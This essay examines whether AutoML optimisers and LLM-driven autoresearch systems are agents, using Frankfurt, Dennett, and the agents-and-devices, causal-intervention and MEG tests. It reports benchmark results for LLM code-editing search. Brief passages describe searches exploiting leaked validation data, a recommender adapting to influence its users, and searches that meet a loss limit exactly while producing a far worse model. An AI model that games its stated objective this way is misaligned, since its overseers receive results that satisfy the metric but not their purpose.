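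The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for people, however. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors to survive and now damages many people's health, but we still regard a craving for cake as the person's own desire rather than a badly stated instruction from evolution. The gap between score and purpose is therefore weak evidence either way about whose goal the system pursues.

A system would give better evidence of having its own goal if it kept pursuing an objective after the engineer had replaced that objective. If the engineer changes the loss and rescores the old trials, a Bayesian optimiser works on the new loss. A frozen controller does carry on as before, because it learned its policy from the old reward, but it is merely out of date and does nothing to prevent an update.

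### Who guides the search

Whose goal the system pursues depends on what "the system" is. An algorithm is a set of rules that does nothing until a computer runs it, and many companies can run it at once with different objectives. The running job is a more plausible candidate. It includes the program, the record of trials and the processors, and it launches training runs that would not otherwise happen.

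But the job, like a clock, is one thing only because people treat it as one. If it crashes and resumes on other machines, it is still the same job because the engineers and their scheduling software identify it as the same.

A search job and its engineers, counted together, can do much more than the job alone, such as notice overfitting, replace a bad metric and buy more computing time. *Extended human agency* (Noller, 2024) defends a view of this general kind, on which AI extends human agency and is more than a tool. But a carpenter and her hammer, counted together, can also revise their plans, even though the carpenter does all the revising. To show that the software adds anything to the agency of the larger unit, one has to find something in the search that the engineers don't control.

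Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, explains that in Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper *The Problem of Action*, a movement is an action if the person guides it while it happens, whatever caused it. Frankfurt's example is a driver who lets his car coast downhill. He is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but he is guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when some mechanism can correct it in this way as it happens. Not all purposive behaviour is action, since the pupils adjust to light without the person guiding them.

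Suppose an engineer starts a search that will run 400 trials overnight, and sets an alarm to wake her if something goes wrong. Like the driver, she guides whether the search continues and what it is for, even if the alarm never sounds. She doesn't guide the choice of trial 212, because she is asleep and probably wouldn't know a better configuration to try even if she were awake. The optimiser corrects the choice of trials, since it is likely to try a different kind of configuration if trial 211 goes badly. Random search makes no such corrections, so its choice of trials isn't even purposive.

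It is unclear whether the optimiser's choice of trial 212 is an action or something more like the widening of a pupil. The optimiser doesn't deliberate, but for Frankfurt that doesn't rule out action. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, quotes his view that the contrast between acting and merely being moved is the same in spiders as in people, so it can't depend on any higher faculty. Guidance is a disputed basis for a theory of action, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds problems in the versions proposed so far. AutoML raises a further difficulty, because Frankfurt's question of whether the agent or only some mechanism inside it does the guiding assumes that we already know what the agent is. Wong makes a similar point about AI in general, that in doubtful cases one has to ask whether a system is an agent before asking which of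 its outputs are actions. The whole animal is the obvious candidate in the spider's case, but for an overnight search the answer depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary.

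## What formal tests of agency say about a search loop

Dennett counts a system as an agent to the extent that treating it as one predicts its behaviour, a standard that suits doubtful cases like the overnight search. In what he calls the intentional stance, an observer assumes that the system has beliefs and desires, works out what a rational agent with them would do, and checks whether the system does it. The observer could also predict the behaviour from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from the system's design (the design stance).

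Someone with the code, the random seed and the first 211 results of a search could predict trial 212 exactly by running the same calculation, but nobody could predict it from the physics of the processors. Without the code, an observer could take the intentional stance and guess that a Bayesian optimiser will try a configuration with a fair chance of beating the best score so far. That guess is useless for random search, because the next draw doesn't depend on earlier scores.

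Several researchers have defined this idea, or something close to it, mathematically. The papers that introduce the three tests below don't apply them to AutoML, so the conclusions about tuning are extrapolated from the definitions using invented examples.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule:

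$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all the rules. The observer can give simpler goals and rules more weight. The calculation also averages over possible error rates, which allows for an agent that makes mistakes.

Three of Dennett's examples show how this should work. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network only reacts, since it picks Go moves without looking ahead, but describing it as a device would take an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win" is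 very short.

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible rules chose the next move from the previous one and what was in front of the triangle. There are about $10^{14}$ such rules, even without random errors. The calculation classified a triangle as a device if it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. It classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, because the moves were about 940 times as probable under that explanation. It also classified as an agent a triangle that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device.

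In one of Orseau and colleagues' small grids, a triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. Their method counted it as an agent only when the observer allowed for changes of goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids like this one.

Successive halving, the procedure Hyperband uses to drop poor trials, is simple enough to analyze with the same formulas. Suppose the program has to choose ten times which of two running trials, A and B, to continue. Each has the lower loss five times, and the program always continues the one with the lower loss. Suppose also that this is always the best choice for getting a low final loss.

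| Explanation | Probability of the ten choices |
|---|---|
| An agent that wants a low loss | 1/11 |
| A device that cannot react to the losses | 1/2,772 |
| A device that reacts to which trial is ahead | 1/36 |

If the observer considers only devices that cannot react to the losses, the probability that the program is an agent is 99.6%. If she considers devices that react to which trial is ahead, the probability falls to 77%. The agent explanation is still more probable because it needs a single error rate for all ten choices, while the device needs one entry for "A is ahead" and another for "B is ahead". This small advantage makes the program a borderline case, much like the thermostat.

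A Gaussian-process optimiser has a better claim to being an agent. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' theory can be uncertain about their environment, learn about it, and aim only for the next reward. An optimiser that maximises expected improvement behaves almost exactly like that. An observer who describes it as an agent has to state only its goal and starting assumptions, because the theory already includes the learning and the choice of the best action, whereas describing it as a device requires writing out the whole calculation. But if she already has the source code, she has to add very little to describe it as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result can depend on what the observer knows, and suggest that the weights could reflect her background knowledge and computing power.

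### Changing the effects of the choice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. If a system makes a single choice between two options, no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the choice. Judging a system only by what it actually does can also make a coincidence look like a purpose. A rock that blocks a pipe, for example, may be exactly the right size by chance.

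"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They make this precise with causal models, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. In their main example, a mouse on ice stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

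$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only a quarter of the time. Heading right then gets the cheese with a probability of 0.30, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will head left. Because its choice responds to the change, the choice counts as a decision. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

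Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm built from such experiments recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent makes the best choice in every situation. Their evidence is this proof and a set of worked examples, not measurements on real systems.

To apply the test to tuning, suppose that a low learning rate leads to a loss of 0.20 and a high one to 0.40. Before the run starts, the experimenter swaps these effects. The methods respond as follows:

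| Method | Do the trials it starts change? | Does the configuration it returns change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | No | No |
| One random draw | No | No |
| Random search that keeps its best trial | No | Yes |
| Hyperband | No, but it continues different ones | Yes |
| TPE, Gaussian process, CMA-ES | Yes, after the first results | Yes |

TPE, which models the settings that tend to go with good scores, returns the low rate in the original world and the high rate in the swapped one. Random search does the same if it has tried both. If the returned configuration is the decision, any method that compares scores is an agent. This standard looks too generous, because random search adapts only in the line of code that picks the smallest number from a list.

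Counting random search as an agent makes some sense, though. Someone who tries on shoes at random and buys the pair that fits best has still chosen that pair because it fits. Kenton and colleagues also mean to capture a weak kind of agency, in contrast to stronger notions that require planning and self-awareness. If the trials are treated as the decisions instead, random search fails the test and TPE still passes. That result agrees better with the earlier finding that random search chooses trials without a prediction or a preference.

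Neither random search nor TPE strictly satisfies the assumptions of the proof, because neither always makes the best choice. Both can miss the best configuration if they make too few draws. Kenton and colleagues warn that without these assumptions their algorithm may find agents where there are none.

### The optimiser or its maker

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a thermostat whose heater now cools the room instead of warming it. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from their makers.

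A fixed default is in the same position as the thermostat. If low learning rates began to produce bad models everywhere, the software's developers would have to change the default. TPE's developers would not have to do anything, because the same code would return a high rate. So although people wrote TPE and chose its objective, in this case the optimiser itself adapts.

The causal test and Butlin's learning test disagree about two kinds of system. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once it is frozen, although the training process is. A frozen controller that has learned to start with a high learning rate would therefore fail the causal test, but Butlin counts it as an agent. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser passes the causal test but fails Butlin's because it chooses each trial as if it were the last. The results differ because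 Butlin's test depends on how a system acquired its behaviour, while the causal test depends on what the system would do if the effects of its choices changed.

The same kind of experiment can also show which quantity a search optimises. If the experimenter changes how the learning rate affects the validation loss but leaves the error on new data alone, the optimiser returns a different configuration. If she changes only the error on new data, it returns the same one. By this test, the optimiser's goal is a low validation loss, not a low error on new data.

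### Goal-directedness as a number

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, go back to Dennett's emphasis on prediction and propose a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The observer picks a possible goal and writes it as a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success the system could achieve, she takes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. She then finds which of these policies best predicts what the system does. The score is the amount by which this prediction beats a random guess. For a single decision with $n$ options, it is

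$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q \in Q_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi}\left[\ln q(d) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $d$ is the option it picks, and $Q_U$ is the set of maximally random policies. Each policy in $Q_U$ gives an option a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(d)}$, and $\beta$ determines how strongly it favours success. With several decisions, the observer adds up the terms.

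Suppose a search has to choose between two configurations, with a utility of 1 for the better and −1 for the worse. If it picks the better one with probability $p$, the best prediction also gives that option the probability $p$, and the score becomes

$$\mathrm{MEG} = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + \ln 2$$

| How often the search picks the better configuration | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
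| 100% | 0.693 |
| 0% | 0.693 |

The value for 80% corresponds to $\beta = \ln 2$. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figures, rounded to 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that always does.

The last row looks wrong, since a search that always returns the worse configuration gets the maximum score for pursuing the better one. MacDermott and colleagues argue that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also suggest that anyone who dislikes the result can give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. An optimiser with one sign reversed would then score −0.693.

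Because MEG comes in degrees, it can distinguish methods that the causal test treats alike. Suppose random search is equally likely to draw either of two configurations each time, and returns the better one if it has drawn it. The chance that it returns the better one after $K$ draws is $1 - 1/2^K$. For the returned configuration, MEG is 0 after one draw, 0.131 after two, 0.316 after three and 0.554 after five. For the draws, MEG is 0 however many there are. By this measure, TPE is more goal-directed than random search with the same budget only if it finds the better configuration more often.

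### When success is easy

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. They first varied how often an otherwise optimal policy moved at random. MEG for the actual reward was 2.4 when the policy moved at random 10% of the time, 0.20 at 50%, and 0.008 at 90%.

The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the goal. For an optimal policy, MEG fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They say MEG fell overall because, when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at the goal. When they searched by computer for the utility function that best predicted the policy, MEG stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal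 explained its behavior better than the stated one.

As noted earlier, a good network is poor evidence of an agent when almost every network in the search space does well, as with DARTS. MEG is accordingly lower in such a space. If only one of 100 networks is good and the search always returns it, MEG is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If 98 are equally good, MEG is $\ln(100/98)$, or about 0.02.

MEG also has the weakness that Kenton and colleagues illustrate with a rock. On a single dataset, a fixed default that happens to be the better of two configurations scores 0.693, the same as an optimiser that found it by comparing them. Measuring across many datasets fixes this. If each configuration is better on half of them, the default scores 0, while an optimiser that always finds the better one still scores 0.693.

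MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a MEG score may not hold when circumstances change, and suggest combining MEG with interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use. They also object that the causal test can give a different result for a mouse when somebody relabels a variable in the model without changing what causes what. MEG avoids this problem, but the observer has to try out many policies in the system's environment. For a search over large neural networks, each try could involve hours of training.

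### Whether the observer supplies the answer

Each of these tests relies on the observer's choice of the rules a device might follow, the variables in a causal diagram, or the utility function for MEG. Abel and colleagues argue that agency is always relative to a frame, drawing partly on Kenton and colleagues, who accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of tuning left out the validation loss, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would label the trained weights as the goal, because they are the closest remaining variable to the loss.

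Abel and colleagues also use an old result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. Anything a system does is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, so every search counts as a perfect optimiser if the only evidence is that its behaviour fits some reward.

MEG gives this empty goal a score of 0, because a goal that is indifferent between all outcomes predicts no better than a random guess. But MEG still allows another empty goal if the observer accepts utilities over the system's own outputs. A fixed default learning rate of 0.001 then counts as perfectly directed at using 0.001. MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the loss. That is sensible, but the observer still has to choose which variables to use.

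In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections to MEG concerns a mouse in a grid without cheese. Every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as a perfect search for cheese, and they conclude that the definition is too permissive. But they also note that MEG is 0 in this case, which seems right for a mouse that cannot affect whether it gets cheese, or for an optimiser tuning a setting that has no effect on the loss.

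The same behavior can fit several descriptions of a goal, some more specific than others. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals could lead it to take the same steps. A search might likewise aim for lower validation loss or higher accuracy on the same examples. If both measures rank the configurations in the same order, an observer cannot tell from the search's final choice which one it pursues.

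Tuning is an easier case than the mouse because an engineer can read the objective in the code. She can also test whether the search optimises loss or accuracy by constructing data on which the two favour different configurations. There may be other descriptions of the goal that no experiment could separate, but these would agree about everything the search could do, so treating them as one seems to lose nothing.

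Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would show whether it is goal-directed. Xu and Rivera had trained a classifier that could tell from a language model's internal activity whether the model had received feedback on every word or word fragment in a passage or on only one. They treat sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness, on the theory that a system with rare rewards has to look further ahead. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that very different internal workings can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying the task.

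That experiment is limited evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used activity rather than weights. It matters even less for an ordinary optimiser. A Gaussian-process optimiser, for example, stores its loss and predictions under names a programmer chose, so no classifier is needed to find its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the defenders' reply that goal-directedness may be elusive in theory and still be useful to measure. They are open to this if people who use the measures state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and say that a low score does not prove that a system lacks goals. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains, which is close to Dennett's standard.

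The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest, but they still differ over what a successful prediction shows. Xu and Rivera take Dennett to mean that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. A realist can answer that something in the system has to explain why the prediction succeeds. For TPE, the explanation is that the program compares scores and uses the result to choose the next trial. It does this regardless of who observes it, even if observers disagree about whether to call it agency.

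### Using a relative verdict

Agency, like speed, is relative to a frame of reference. Speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. Similarly, an engineer who fixes the variables in advance can compare two search methods and predict how they will respond to changes in their surroundings.

Kenton and colleagues show the value of this with a content recommendation system. Some researchers had proposed scoring such a system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to the content will also change the model, and therefore the score. The system will then adapt to how its recommendations influence people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. The original diagram did not show this because it left out how the model depended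 on the data.

Tuning has a similar hazard if one of the data preparation options in the search space accidentally leaks the validation answers into training. The causal test implies that an optimiser will favour this option, since it responds to anything that lowers the validation loss, whatever happens to the error on new data. A fixed default would include the leak only by chance. Random search would return a leaking configuration if it drew one, but would not then draw them more often. TPE would start to propose more of them as soon as the first good scores came in.

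## Language models that write and run the training code

In classical AutoML a fixed algorithm chooses the trials, but in some newer systems a large language model does. It reads a record of earlier experiments, then writes a new version of the training program and a reason for the change. This looks more like acting for reasons than a classical optimiser's search does, but the loop around the model is simple, and the stated reasons may not determine its choices.

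### One cycle of autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, published a small program called autoresearch, in which a language model repeatedly edits the script that trains a much smaller one with about 50 million parameters. The smaller model's score, in bits per byte, is the average number of bits it would need to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better.

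Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, rebuilt the loop and printed its prompt in full. The prompt starts with the goal of minimising validation bits per byte. It then gives the complete training script that has scored best so far, the results of previous experiments, and the best score, and ends with the rules. The model may change anything in the script, including the architecture and the training algorithm, but a second file that the script relies on is read-only. Training stops after exactly five minutes, and a script that uses too much memory will crash. The model should also keep the script simple, and prefer a small gain from deleting code to a large gain from adding complexity.

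The language model returns one line stating the change and the reason for it, followed by a complete new script. The program runs this script for five minutes on one graphics processor and measures the score. If the score is the best so far, the new script replaces the old one in the next prompt. Otherwise, the program keeps the old script and records the attempt only in the list of results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best script trains an eight-layer network and scores 0.988. The model returns a script that trains a six-layer network, on the grounds that a smaller network processes more text in five minutes. The score improves to 0.985, so the next prompt contains the six-layer script. The model then raises the learning rate, and the score worsens to 0.990. The following prompt still contains the six-layer script, and a record that the higher rate did not help. The language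 model's own weights never change, so anything it carries over from one cycle to the next has to be in the prompt.

### Trees and populations of programs

Because autoresearch always builds on the best script so far, it abandons any change that makes results worse at first but would lead to better ones later. Other systems keep several alternatives. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, AIDE, which builds a tree in which every node is a complete program. At each step, a fixed rule decides whether to draft a new program, debug one that crashed or improve one that works. The language model then writes the code, and an improvement is supposed to contain only one change. A related system, ML-Master, chooses which branch to extend by weighing each branch's rewards so far against the number of times the search has visited it.

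AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps a population of programs. Language models propose changes to selected programs, and automatic tests score the results. Real and colleagues' evolutionary search for image networks worked similarly, but its mutations were random. Ferreira and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve could be used for the autoresearch task, but they left it out of their comparison.

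In these systems, a conventional algorithm selects which program to work on next, and the language model determines how to change it. It is therefore too strong to say that the language model runs the search in AIDE, though it may control what each experiment contains.

### What is new

Classical optimisers, and even the search algorithm in AgentNAS, search a space that a person or program has already defined. In autoresearch, the space consists of every script that will run. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) makes the same contrast between AutoML systems, which search predefined configurations, and coding agents, which read and write files and run commands as a programmer would.

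Ferreira and colleagues needed a conventional search space for their classical methods, so they had a program collect every variable in Karpathy's script that had a name in capitals and a fixed value. This produced 14 hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates, and people set the range of each. An optimiser confined to this list can add layers, but it cannot invent a new kind of layer or rewrite the loss.

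With a language model, the reason for a trial is also written in words, which is new; a Bayesian optimiser's reason is a number. The language model can draw on what people have written about neural networks as well as on the scores.

A language model can repair a failed run by reading the error message and changing the code. A classical optimiser treats a crash as just a very bad result. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, gave every trial that ran out of memory a penalty score of 100 so that the optimisers would learn to avoid similar trials. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports 64 automatic repairs during a 27-day campaign, 52 of which worked on the first attempt.

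Au and colleagues found that AIDE often failed to reuse its repairs. The language model sees an error message only when it is fixing that crash, so it repeats the mistake in other branches of the tree. In their tests, 46% of AIDE's programs hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run. When Au and colleagues added a list of known errors and fixes shared by all branches, the figure fell to 7.8%. Over 90 runs on prediction tasks with tabular data, gold medals (scores in the top 10% of the human leaderboard) rose from 22 to 38. Both versions used GPT-5-mini, so the repetition came from what the surrounding program put in the prompt, not from a limit of the model.

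### Nine methods, 24 hours each

Ferreira and colleagues tested nine methods on the autoresearch task, running each three times with 24 hours of training time per run on one graphics processor. Four were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which uses decision trees as its surrogate. Another four relied on a language model. One edited the code, as in autoresearch, one only chose values for the 14 hyperparameters, and two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. The ninth, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

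The main experiments used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the code-editing and Centaur methods with stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Every method started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

| Method | Mean best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5 | 0.9763 | 15% |
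| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code editing with Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code editing with Qwen3.5 | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, rebuilt from its paper | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, from a software library | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 choosing the 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |

The whole range is narrow. Going from 0.991 to 0.9739 raises the average probability per byte from about 50.3% to 50.9%.

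Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing does not close the gap to the best classical methods, even with the strongest models they tried. For Opus 4.6, the result is better described as a tie, because its average was only 0.0002 behind TPE's and the standard deviation between runs of the same method was about ten times that. Code editing with Opus 4.6 also had a better average than CMA-ES. The conclusion holds for weaker models. With the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, code editing ended at 0.9910, no better than where it started. With Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 87–94% of the trials failed, mostly because the new script crashed.

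The 24 hours did not include the time that the language models took to write, which favours them. The classical methods also had an advantage, because they searched ranges that people had already narrowed to sensible values.

The memory failures are evidence about whether a language model learns from its results. Both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, which had a failure rate of 56%. Ferreira and colleagues say that both versions had the full history of trials, and infer that the models failed to learn which settings use too much memory. But their comparison of the two versions shows that the one from the software library hid failed trials from the surrogate, so its 61% failure rate is little evidence about learning. The other version's 48% rate is better evidence, because that version did not hide the failures and still ran out of memory only slightly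 less often than random search.

A low failure rate doesn't prove that a model learns. When Qwen3.5 chose only hyperparameters, 1% of its trials ran out of memory, because it hardly moved away from the starting values. Opus 4.6 got down to 5% while making real progress, but this could also be because the prompt warns about memory and small edits to a working script seldom increase memory use much.

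### A hybrid that does better than either

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On 30% of the trials, the language model receives this proposal along with the search distribution's centre, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It can then replace the proposal with its own configuration, and Qwen3.5 did so every time. CMA-ES updates its distribution after every trial, whether it or the language model chose the configuration.

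On trial 136 of one run, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and full-length attention in every layer, which lets each word draw on the whole preceding passage. The language model changed the batch size to 64 and the attention to a short window, which needs less memory. This configuration achieved a new best score for the run. Graphics processors handle powers of two efficiently, which CMA-ES could have learned only by trial and error, if at all.

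However, the language model's share of the success is modest. In the same run, it chose 32% of the trials, but those produced only 6 of the 24 improvements, so a trial that CMA-ES chose was slightly more likely to set a new record. When Ferreira and colleagues let Qwen3.5 choose 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, which is worse than random search. Opus 4.6, choosing the usual 30% of trials, gave the best result of the study. It beat TPE by more than the spread between runs of either method, though each method ran only three times.

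### Ten thousand experiments from a menu

Li asked whether language models that design experiments search over architectures or only adjust hyperparameters. Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In a statistical analysis, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the hyperparameters within an architecture explained 6%. Li concludes that the models did search over architectures.

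This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models chose architecture components from a menu instead of writing architectures themselves. They filled in a structured form that offered six backbones (networks trained in advance that turn video frames into features), five encoders to combine the frames and four ways to summarise the result. How much of the variation comes from architecture depends largely on how different these options are.

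Suppose that half the experiments use a backbone that scores 0.90, half use one that scores 0.55, and hyperparameters move each score up or down by 0.01. Architecture then accounts for more than 99% of the variation, even if somebody chose the backbones at random. Li's data look somewhat like this. All of the best 100 experiments used the same backbone, V-JEPA 2, and 92% of the worst 100 used another family, DINOv3.

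Li also compared search methods by their best score after 50 experiments:

| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| The models' experiments in random order | 0.988 |
| TPE choosing among the models' experiments | 0.987 |
| The language models | 0.985 |
| Random search from scratch | 0.965 |

These scores are higher than 0.9245, the campaign's best result according to Li, so only the differences between them are useful. The top two rows draw on experiments the language models had already designed. Taking those experiments in random order can reach the models' late successes early, so it would do well even if the models had learned steadily throughout. Li rightly says these rows do not show that random search is better.

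Random search from scratch is the more informative baseline, and the language models beat it by 0.02. But Li counted only experiments run after the last of four software bugs was fixed, so the models probably had thousands of earlier results to draw on, while random search began with none. Random search's best configurations also used V-JEPA 2, so choosing the right backbone from six options evidently takes no reasoning, although the language models may have settled on it sooner.

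### Newer models and harder goals

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, kept Karpathy's set-up but changed the goal. The trained model only has to score below 1.05 bits per byte, and the aim is to reduce one of nine other measures, such as the number of parameters, the memory used in training or the time the model takes to answer. Each search gets 100 experiments of about ten minutes each. They tested six programs that organise a language model's experiments, using Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and included TPE in the Opus 5 comparison.

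TPE came last by a wide margin. It reduced a model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the best language-model system reached 13.2 million. A simple loop that changes one script at a time, much like autoresearch, reached 15.2 million. It came second overall with both language models, ahead of several far more elaborate systems.

The reversal since Ferreira and colleagues' study is due in large part to the search space. TPE still had to choose from a preset list of hyperparameters, and many of the savings came from changes that are not on any such list. In one search, for example, the system stored a single block of the network and applied it eight times, with separately learned multipliers at each depth. Researchers had recently published a similar idea, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the discovery was new. The comparison also does not show that a language model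 is a better search strategy than TPE, because the two searched different spaces. Each result comes from only one training seed.

The searches kept closely to the stated goal. In shorter searches for the smallest model, the simple loop returned a model that scored 1.0497 when the limit was 1.05, and one that scored 1.9963 when Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2. The second model had 0.7 million parameters instead of 18.9 million and was much worse at predicting text. Programs that a search had tuned for ten minutes of training also lost their advantage over a longer run, a problem that resembles overtuning. After an hour, one scored 0.9478, while Karpathy's original script scored 0.9295.

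*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a system four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, from teaching a model to solve coding problems to removing unneeded weights from a network. The system can check its progress with a quick test but never has access to the final one. Chi and colleagues then run the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours. On their scale, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible score is 1.

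Across 29 configurations of six systems, the mean score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and 124 of the 290 attempts did worse than the original algorithm. Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 kept the way the model learns and changed only things like training length or hyperparameters. These averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the loss, the data, the update rule or the source of supervision, and averaged 0.226. The gap does not measure the benefit of these deeper changes themselves, because another language model classified the submissions and the stronger systems made deeper changes more often.

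The answer to Li's question is therefore mixed when language models aren't given a list of options to choose from. More than half of the submissions amounted to tuning. The share that went beyond tuning rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 64% at the highest, while the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

One submission is especially relevant to agency. The task was to remove weights from a language model in one pass, and the original method left it with a perplexity of 53.4. The system's first attempt was much worse, at 572. It traced the failure to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, fixed that, added two rounds of retraining absent from the original method, and finished at about 13. If having a goal requires the ability to find another way when the first fails, this is better evidence of a goal than a high score would be. A classical optimiser could only have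 recorded the 572 and tried another configuration. However, the engineers still set the goal, and a language model does not make that goal its own just by finding new ways to reach it.

### Learning from the results of experiments

On Butlin's account, an agent must have learned from how its outputs change its later inputs. He argued that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because their outputs during training do not change their later inputs. If the training text continues with "dog" but the model gives "cat" a higher probability, the training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the next input still contains "dog".

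In autoresearch, the script such a model writes determines the score in its next prompt, but its weights stay fixed, so the result doesn't train it. Reading the results in its prompt may still be a kind of learning within a run, and it could be enough if the model came to choose experiments for what they made possible later. The failures in LLAMBO suggest that Qwen3.5 learned little this way, and a model that avoids a setting because it crashed last time has learned only about that setting.

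In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 35 billion parameters to work through machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The model has up to 12 hours for each task, in which it inspects data, writes code, starts experiments, returns to earlier solutions and decides what to submit. It also chooses which solution to work on, whereas AIDE uses an outside search rule for that choice.

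The training had three stages, and Du and colleagues measured how often the model won a medal on 22 competitions that they had kept out of it:

| Stage | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9% |
| After imitating general coding and tool use | 47.0% |
| After imitating other models' machine learning work | 62.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7% |

Only the last training stage counts toward agency on Butlin's test, because it alone rewards the model for the effects of its own outputs. The two imitation stages do not count, however much they improve the model's score, because they resemble training a controller to copy another controller's learning rates.

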